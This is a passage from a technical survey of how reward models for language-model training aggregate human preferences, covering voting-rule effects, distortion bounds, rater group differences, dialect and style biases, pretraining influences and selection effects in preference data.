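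The ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. If A and B are equally common, the Borda formula puts B first only when C makes up more than 20% of the responses drawn for comparison. Below 20%, it puts A first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that example, raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

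As a result, the developer's sampling affects the learned rewards independently of raters' opinions. A language model often produces many versions of the same answer with slightly different wording. Halpern and colleagues explain that each near-copy counts as another opponent, so the copies can change the rewards of unrelated responses. In the example, extra copies of C would help the minority that prefers B.

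Random flips can also change a ranking by Borda count if the flip rate differs between pairs of responses to a prompt. If the rate is the same for every pair, all the average win rates move towards 50% in proportion, and the order stays the same. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 90% and B to C 88%. If A and C are both long and raters flip 30% of the choices between them, A's recorded win rate against C drops to 66%. A's average then falls from 72.5% to 60.5%, below B's 66.5%, so the model ranks B above A even though the majority is still right about every pair.

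### Majority votes and single labels

A developer who has several raters for each comparison can keep only the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the learned reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat in a majority vote. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, then A comes first. This ranking satisfies the majority but ignores how many raters disagree, so A would still come first if 49% of raters put it last.

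Xiao and colleagues also offer a reason why human feedback works well in practice despite the problems with Borda counts. They argue that developers usually have only one rater label each comparison. They prove that, in this case, if a majority of raters would prefer one response to each of the others, that response gets the highest learned reward.

With one label per comparison, however, the "majority" is a single rater. Suppose a different rater, chosen at random, labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same reward. The theorem guarantees that the model agrees with the recorded labels, but those labels are more likely to rank B first than to rank A first. A reward model also learns from similar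 comparisons on other prompts, so its fit again reflects the mixture of opinions.

The penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point does not solve the problem either. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* shows that the Borda rule still violates important standards for fair voting when training includes such a penalty.

### Strength of preference

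A developer may care more about which response does users the most good on average than about which one gets the most votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The wealthier applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the minority who need the grant.

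Suppose 80% of raters have a high income and a reward gap of 1 against mentioning the grant, while the other 20% have a low income and a gap of 5 in favour. The average gap is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 in favour of mentioning it. But high-income raters choose the response that mentions the grant 27% of the time and low-income raters 99% of the time, so raters overall choose it in only 41% of comparisons. The model therefore learns a gap of 0.35 against mentioning the grant.

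The low-income raters lose influence because the rate at which they choose an option can't exceed 100%, however strongly they prefer it. A gap of 5 already produces a 99% preference, so a gap of 10 would add almost nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the difference between the pooled fit and an average over individuals depends on how widely preferences are spread.

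Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a similar effect, using some options that were worth the same to everyone and others that were worth a lot to half the population and nothing to the rest. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda counts. Under the Borda formula, an option worth 1.8 to half the people and 0 to the other half, for an average of 0.9, ranks level with one worth 0.4 to everybody.

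Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit correctly ranks responses by average value if, roughly speaking, people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. A group that cares unusually strongly about one kind of response breaks this condition. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the correct ranking from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. For example, comparisons would show a 50% preference both in a population where nobody cares which response they get and in one split evenly between two passionate camps.

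Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value this missing information can cost. They describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case. Each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and a number β describes how reliably choices follow these values. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

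(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method could deliver only 40% of the achievable value. For large β, the worst case for ordinary human feedback training is at least about twice as bad as this limit. It becomes much worse when the policy must also stay close to its starting point, and may have no upper bound, depending on how the developer picks the pairs for comparison.

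These are worst cases, not estimates for real systems. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more favourable conclusion by considering the source of the compared responses. If they have the same distribution as the model's outputs before this training, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible policy. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

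The average value across users can still be high when one group gets a poor result. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers systems that have some information about each user and can answer different groups differently. If half the users value only one response and half value only another, any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average value of 0.5, while a policy that can use group membership achieves 1. The paper's method gives a guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap.

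They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. The developer has to specify the groups in advance, and the method helps only if group membership helps predict preferences. It also takes preferences as the target. That would suit a dispute about tone, but in the dispute about the paracetamol dose, the method could give the wrong figure to the group that already believes it.

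### When the model overrules everyone

So far, we have assumed that every response can have its own score. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features that responses share, so it can contradict a preference that all raters hold. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this with an example that needs only one rater.

In a numerical version, responses have two features, detail and politeness, which the rater weights at 0.1 and 1, respectively. The reward model also adds up weighted features, but the total size of its weights is limited.

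| Response | Detail | Politeness | Rater's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The rater ranks A first, then C, then B. A's level of detail is very different from that of B and C, while all three are almost equally polite. The loss falls most when the model puts nearly all of its limited weight on detail, and the model then ranks B above C.

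Disagreement between raters can have the same effect without an explicit limit. If some raters reward a feature and others punish it, a large weight on that feature produces large losses on one side or the other, so training keeps the weight small. A dispute about one quality can therefore lead the model to overrule raters on a pair where they all agree. Earlier work proved this for models that add up weighted features, and Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can also happen with more flexible formulas and small neural networks. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, because a few principles will all agree on a pair more often than many people will.

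As a remedy, Halpern and colleagues study changing which comparisons the developer collects. They prove, under some further assumptions, that a simple additive model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every combination of feature differences evenly and all the differences are equally large. The model can still contradict a majority. They caution that the additive model with fixed features is a convenient special case, since developers often train the features together with the weights.

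## Do real reward models show the distortions that the theory predicts?

The calculations for reward models started from assumed biases, such as a group of raters who like bullet points. To attribute a real reward model's bias to its raters, a researcher would have to show that groups of raters choose differently, that the model favours some groups or styles, and that the raters' choices caused this bias. Most studies address only one of these claims.

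### How much do groups of raters differ?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive. Each participant rated five randomly chosen responses on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness.

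The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 50% of women's ratings were above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of men's would be. For emotional awareness, 50% among white participants would correspond to 59% among Black participants. Of the 70 comparisons between a demographic group and a reference group, seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, although several of the seven were too clear to be due to chance. Germans and Americans did not differ detectably on any of the five qualities.

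The statistical model behind these figures estimates one shift for each group, the same for every response. Such a shift reflects how harshly or generously a group rates in general, so it cancels when one person compares two responses. The ratings therefore don't show that men and women, or Black and white participants, would prefer different responses.

To find that out, both groups have to compare the same responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset called MultiPref, in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 of these, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups named opposite winners in 9.2% of those 2,885. In a second dataset, the researchers who built a benchmark and the experts they had recruited named opposite winners in 8.5% of such cases.

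Some reversals would occur even if the two groups had the same mix of opinions. Suppose 80% of crowdworkers and 80% of experts prefer response A to response B, and nobody calls a tie. A random pair of people from either group will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. When a pair of crowdworkers agree with each other and a pair of experts do too, the two pairs will choose opposite responses 11% of the time. The observed 9.2% is therefore evidence of a difference between the groups only if two pairs from the same group would contradict each other less often than that.

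Jha's test of AI judges is better evidence of a systematic difference. Three judges all agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation because the effect was smallest for the most consistent judge.

The PRISM dataset of Kirk and colleagues deliberately covers controversial, value-laden topics, on which demographic groups might be expected to differ. But as Jha points out, each conversation had only one participant, so no two people rated the same response. If older and younger participants gave different scores, they might have different tastes, or they might have talked about different things.

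### Can a small group difference matter?

Several findings suggest that a person's group only weakly predicts their opinions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and only 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. In responses simulated by AI models, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and up to 67% of the variation in confidence in banks. The study covers survey attitudes, not ratings of AI responses, but its results are a reason to be cautious about using AI models to stand in for groups of raters.

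Studies of raters are more mixed. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites earlier work in which raters' attributes affected how they labelled sentiment, hate speech and toxicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that individual preferences may matter more than group membership in some datasets. People in the same group also disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement.

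A group difference can explain very little of the variation between raters and still change a reward model. Suppose one group chooses the more formal of two responses 55% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 45% of the time. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in choices. But with enough data, individual differences average out and each group's small shared tendency remains. A reward model trained on the first group alone would therefore score the formal response 0.20 higher than the other response, and one trained on the second group alone would score it 0.20 lower.

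The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the reversals in MultiPref. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts ranked six language models in the same order, because their disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha conjectures that the disagreements would not cancel out in reward models, because these learn from individual comparisons. But a reward model also averages across comparisons with similar features, so it would learn only the disagreements that correlate with some recognisable feature of the responses.

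### Reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models treat African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and converted the prompts and responses into the dialect with a rule-based program. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

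All 17 models chose the better response less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by as much as seven, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. Before the conversion, one model correctly scored a refusal to answer the iPhone question above a response that gave out the PIN, but afterward it scored the response with the PIN higher.

This loss must come from the models being worse at telling good responses from bad ones, because both responses were in the dialect and a fixed penalty on it would lower their scores equally. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, which they suggest partly explains the loss. If they are right, the problem is a shortage of labels for such text, and the existing labels could all be correct.

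The researchers then compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. Every model scored the version in standard American English, which the paper calls White Mainstream English, higher by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models scored replies in standard English higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. A directional bias against the dialect would produce this pattern.

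The result was less consistent on text written by people. In 2,365 pairs, mostly social media posts and their standard English equivalents, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American Language and two had no significant preference. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward wording in the converted text. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the conversion rules for pronunciation spellings 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The test on human-written text also has a weakness, because social media posts without a prompt are unlike what reward models normally score.

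A preference for standard English is not necessarily an error. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. If a reward model is meant to predict what these users want, favouring standard replies could be correct for many of them. The loss of accuracy on text in the dialect is harder to justify, because people who write in it may get less helpful or less safe responses.

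### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Most of the data came from 493 questions in American opinion surveys. A reward model scored each possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then rated how closely these percentages matched each group's actual answers, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

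How well a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. In a second test, on PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. In the survey data, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was highest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

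This agreement between models could come from similar training data, but it could also come partly from the method, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into percentages. A gap of 1 becomes 73% and 27%, and a gap of 2 becomes 88% and 12%, although the model prefers the same answer in both cases. If the scores are almost equal, each answer gets about 50%, so the model matches an evenly divided group better than a group that is 90% on either side. Models with closely spaced scores would then all appear to match groups with divided opinions better than people with extreme views.

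Elle's groups are also survey respondents, not the people who trained the models, so a close match with a group does not show that its members supplied the labels. Elle also found social stereotypes in the models, but these varied between models.

### Length, lists and jargon

The best evidence of distorted rewards concerns style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used a language model to write two versions of a response to each, one with more of the feature but otherwise as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

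The models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and vagueness. It was only about 15% for lists because people liked the lists too, so a strong preference for a style can match what people want.

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used for training. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

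Under the formula, even a model that learned the pattern accurately would score the list version higher well over 65.5% of the time, so the 89.5% doesn't show that the models exaggerated the pattern. The 89.5% is how often the list version got the higher score, however small the gap. If two responses differ only in their formatting and the model has learned a gap of 0.64 in favour of lists, the version with a list will get the higher score every time.

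The training data do not show that raters liked jargon, either. When people judged the controlled pairs, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the five features (−0.12 on average), while one strong reward model's choices correlated positively (0.36). Perhaps the original raters chose responses for their content, and the better responses also happened to have more jargon. The reward model would then have learned to reward jargon from raters who did not care for it. But different people judged the controlled pairs, so the original raters may still have liked jargon.

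Real reward models also depart from the formula when raters disagree. An even split should give a reward gap of zero, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that gaps were about as large on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed. This was true both of models trained on majority votes and of models trained on every rater's label. A likely reason is that the features a reward model uses to estimate the gap may not indicate that a pair is divisive. The size of a reward gap is therefore poor evidence of how many people share the preference.

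### What would show that the raters caused it?

A direct test would hold everything constant except the raters. Two groups would compare the same pairs of responses, and the researcher would train one reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same base model (the language model that becomes the reward model). Both reward models could then score new pairs. The researcher would also need to train models on random halves of a single group to learn how much two reward models differ by chance. MultiPref would allow this test with crowdworkers and experts as the two groups, but Jha used it only to study AI judges and rankings of language models.

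Ali and colleagues came closest. They trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time, and used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses.

| Raters compared | Quality scored | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberal raters |
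| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white raters |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with female raters |

Both scales run from 0 to 1. Emotional awareness was a yes-or-no judgement, so the first difference means about five more responses in every hundred passed. All three differences were statistically significant.

However, some of the difference between the trained models may come from the responses rather than the raters' group. Each participant saw only five responses from a common pool of 1,761. The 138 Black participants can have rated at most 690 responses, or 39% of the pool, so most of the responses that white participants rated were probably missing from the Black participants' data. Using seven models does not solve this problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. Another sample of raters might have given a different result.

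The experiment also used direct preference optimisation, so it did not test a reward model. The AI scorer may apply its own standard of emotional awareness, perhaps one closer to that of liberal or white raters, so its scores can show that the trained models differ but not which group was right. Two human experts checked the scorer on only 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time.

If the differences are real, they are small compared with the effects of some technical choices. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between female and male raters.

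Other experiments changed the labels without changing the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra comparisons in which the response with more of a stylistic feature was labeled as worse. The average difference between how often the models preferred such responses and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Labels can therefore change a reward model's bias, whatever caused it.

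Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, traced bias to individual labels. An influence function estimates how a model's errors on a chosen test set would change if one training example counted slightly more. With a test set in which the better response is always concise, the most harmful comparisons are likely to be those where a rater favoured length. Min and colleagues reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses, and their method found the altered labels better than GPT-4o or the other methods they tried. When they applied it to the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. This is not an estimate of the overall error rate, because the method picked out suspicious cases. If the data also identified the raters, the same technique could test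 whether harmful labels come disproportionately from one group.

### Values that come from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text in a stage called pretraining. The reward model could pick up its preferences in that stage, before it is trained on raters' choices.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same comparisons.

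The new study found the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and the Gemma-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

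Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference in values narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped. In a series of runs with different amounts of data, roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, but that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

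This experiment holds the labels constant and changes the base model, whereas a test of the raters' influence would do the reverse. It shows that two reward models can differ in their values even when their raters do not. Labels also matter, since training on the same comparisons moved the two models closer together. The main limitation is that one-word answers are very unlike the responses that reward models usually score, although the earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

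Pretraining is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the findings on dialect and opinions. A language model trained mostly on standard English, or on text prejudiced against African American Language, could pass on a bias to a reward model even if the raters were perfectly fair. Mire and colleagues mention racial biases from pretraining that later training may hide without removing. Pretraining is less likely to explain the whole preference for lists, because the training comparisons also clearly favor lists.

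### Comparison with the health-spending case

In the study of medical costs, the researchers had both the recorded label and separate measures of the target for the same patients, and changing the label removed most of the racial gap. Each of the reward model studies lacks at least one of these elements.

| Study | Compares labels from different groups? | Separate measure of the target? | What did the researchers change in training? |
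|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending | Yes, costs of equally sick patients | Yes, illness and laboratory tests | The label |
| Mire and colleagues | No | Partly, the original choices applied to converted text | Nothing |
| Elle | No | No, opinions have no correct answer | Nothing |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | No | Partly, a majority of three other people | Added comparisons |
| Ali and colleagues | Yes | No | The raters' group, and unintentionally the responses |
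| Christian and colleagues | No | No | The base model |

None of these studies directly tests whether a difference between groups of raters causes a bias in a reward model. The evidence for stylistic bias comes closest to the health-spending case, because it combines controlled pairs, a matching pattern in the training data and a change in the model after the labels were changed. But its measure of quality is another set of human opinions, which may share the original raters' weaknesses. For questions with checkable answers, a researcher could replace those opinions with an independent standard, as the health researchers did with laboratory tests. For tone or politics, even a perfect experiment could show only that different raters produce different rewards, because there is no independent standard for the right answer.

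## Does human feedback have its own version of the selective-labels problem?

Human feedback can have selective labels, because the training data for a reward model pass through at least six selection steps, each of which can leave judgements out. Guerdan and colleagues hold that selective labels do not arise when people rate text. This is true when hired raters rate every comment on a fixed list.

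| Selection of | Who selects | Can the selection depend on the judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users who write them, then the developer who samples them | Indirectly, if people's tastes affect what they ask |
| Responses | The language model that generates them | Indirectly, if earlier judgements shaped that model |
| Pairs to compare | The developer | Only if the developer chooses pairs by predicted judgements |
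| Voluntary feedback | The users | Yes, if pleased or annoyed users click more often |
| Hired raters | The developer or a data company | Yes, if applicants have to agree with the developer |
| Judgements to keep | The developer | Yes, if a filter removes disagreement |

The last column matters because reweighting can correct for selection based on recorded facts, as in the bail example, but not for selection that depends on the judgement itself.

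Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on human feedback, that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

### How developers choose prompts, responses and pairs

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one of the more detailed accounts, describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users produce far more conversations than raters can judge. The team removed some for privacy and safety, dropped prompts that closely resembled others, and adjusted the rest so that no character supplied more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% were opening turns.

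The team also wanted prompts that the model handled badly, and first looked for prompts whose responses had a low average reward. This failed because comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean the responses were poor. Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, and sampling by average reward over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The team switched to prompts whose responses varied widely in reward, because this spread depends only on the differences between rewards.

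The responses that raters see depend on the model that writes them. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons of responses from the current family of models, because models differ in the responses they tend to write. The data then contain little information about responses that these models rarely write. They may also contain many near-copies of the responses that these models write often. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that such near-copies can significantly change the learned rewards.

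Meta's team then removed pairs whose responses differed too much in superficial features, such as length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from relying on them. Such a filter does not depend on anyone's judgement, but it reduces overlap. If raters never compare a very long response with a very short one, the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores such a pair.

### When users decide whether to give feedback

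In Meta's general chatbot, users can press and hold a response to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1% of responses receive one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and labeled every response without a heart as negative (0), much as some medical datasets record untested patients as healthy.

The researchers also deliberately over-represented hearts, to make them 10% of the million training examples. This selection depends entirely on the label, but it does not distort the ranking if the developer drops responses without hearts at random. Dropping them this way multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every response, which adds 4.7 to every score and leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

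Users' choice of which responses to heart is more harmful, because it depends on the kind of response as well as its quality. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation. Users seldom reward a refusal, so the model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. When the researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, the bias hardly changed.

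Nie and colleagues found similar patterns in thumbs-up reactions. Users often didn't press the button when the model asked a clarifying question but pressed it after the final answer, so a model trained on these reactions favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the closest formal match to selective labels. They study signals such as copying a response, and write the recorded feedback as:

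Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the response, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that opinion. Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a casual chat reply. Of the users who like each response, 50% copy the factual answer but only 5% copy the chat reply. The overall copy rates are 40% and 4%, so a model trained on copies would score the factual answer far higher, although users like both equally. The arithmetic is the same as for undetected crime, with the chance of copying in place of the chance of arrest.

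Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate satisfaction, Ŷ, and another to estimate the chance of acting, T̂. If a user did not copy a response, the chance that the user liked it anyway is:

Ŷ(1 − T̂)/(1 − ŶT̂)

In the example, this chance is 67% for the factual answer and 79% for the chat reply. The method uses these chances as provisional labels, retrains both networks and repeats the process.

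The researchers prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct, but this condition is hard to meet because the copy rate reveals only the product of the share of users who are satisfied and the share of satisfied users who copy. A copy rate of 40% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and half of them copy, or that 50% are satisfied and 80% of them copy. The training equations treat the two networks symmetrically, so something else has to determine which one represents satisfaction.

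In tests on three datasets, ImplicitRM predicted preferences better than a model that treated silence as dislike. On one safety dataset, it explained 79% of the variation, compared with 55% for the other model. But the researchers simulated users' silence from explicit ratings, so the tests do not show how well the method would separate whether users were satisfied from whether they acted in real usage logs.

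### Hiring raters and filtering their judgements

Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. People outside those workforces contribute nothing, however many comparisons a developer buys. If the developer also tests applicants on their judgements, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, someone who disagrees with the researchers about tone is less likely to label any responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share working conditions may make correlated errors, in which case a thousand of them provide less evidence than a thousand independent raters would.

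Filters can remove disagreement from the data after raters have scored it. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, researchers dropped about 10% of samples because raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. Across all stages of quality control, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), collected three to five judgements of each pair and kept the three that agreed most. Suppose five raters give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, where positive numbers favour response B. The average of all five is 0.2, which rounds to a tie, but the average of the three closest scores (2, 2 and 1) rounds to 2. The filter therefore turns a three-to-two split into a clear preference for B. The researchers also discarded pairs whose three closest scores differed by more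 than two points, and left ties out of reward-model training.

Filters based on agreement can affect a large part of the data, and they remove differences in taste along with mistakes. In the MultiPref dataset, *Diverging Preferences* found real disagreement about which response was better in about 39% of pairs.

Nie and colleagues tested such filtering and found no benefit. Three raters judged each pair of responses for how engaging they were. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs correctly predicted 70.9% of unanimous test judgements, and one trained on a single random rater's label for every pair predicted 71.0%. The figure before this training was 66.8%. The researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

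On test labels from one random rater, accuracy barely rose (59.0%, 59.0% and 60.2%). Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to measure progress. But the models may also have improved on unanimous pairs but not on divided ones, and testing only on unanimous pairs would not detect this.

Developers can also filter with a reward model instead of people. In its large-scale stage, *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept a pair without relabelling it if an existing reward model confidently agreed with its label. About five million pairs passed a similar check. A wrong label would also pass if the existing model made the same error.

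### Comparisons as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the theory of medical trials to work out when recorded choices can predict the missing ones. The treatment is the prompt and two responses shown to a rater, (x, y, y′), and the outcome is the rater's choice, L. Every rater has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every comparison they might see, just as every patient has a potential outcome for every drug. The data contain only each rater's choices for the comparisons they saw.

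Three conditions are sufficient to recover the average potential choice:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one this person would make when shown this comparison.
- No confounding: the comparisons people see are unrelated to how they would choose. In symbols, L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′).
- Overlap: every comparison has some chance of appearing, so 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

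Together they give:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

Without confounding, the people who saw a comparison would, on average, choose as everyone else would. Consistency means that the data record their choices, and overlap means that there are choices to record. The log-odds of the average choice then give the difference in reward between the two responses.

Literal overlap is impossible because no dataset can contain every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features determines the rewards. The data then need to cover every combination of these features. Some combinations are naturally rare. For example, few answers are both complete and very short.

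Confounding can arise when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. In a numerical version of the example with medical experts, half of all users are experts. Experts choose a jargon-filled answer over a plain one 80% of the time, whatever the topic, while other users choose it 30% of the time. Experts write 80% of technical prompts and 20% of everyday ones.

| Who judges the answers | Jargon preferred on technical prompts | Jargon preferred on everyday prompts |
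|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 70% | 40% |
| A random user | 55% | 55% |

In this example, the topic has no effect on anyone's taste, yet data from the prompt writers make jargon seem to suit technical topics. Assigning raters at random removes this false pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard.

Whether a developer should use the random design depends on whose preferences the reward model should predict. If it should predict the preferences of the people who ask technical questions, 70% is correct and 55% is wrong. If it should serve a layperson who asks a technical question, the developer needs the 30% figure rather than either average. Under random assignment, both groups judge both kinds of prompt, so the data can provide that figure if they identify each rater's group.

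Meta's team had some annotators judge responses in other people's conversations, and had others chat with a character themselves and judge its replies.

### Two experiments with missing combinations

The first experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concerns correlated features. It used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which responses have scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers computed every label from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, so no rater chose between the responses. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated.

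| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In every pair in the shifted data, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. A model learns from such conflicts which feature counts for more, but they become rare as the correlation between the features rises. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The share is 50% at a correlation of zero and about 14% at 0.9. Test data similar to the training data also contains few conflicts, so it hardly reveals the problem.

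The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the middle of the table is realistic. Conflicting pairs are rare but do exist, so more data would help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the drop as a statistical difficulty rather than a complete failure of overlap.

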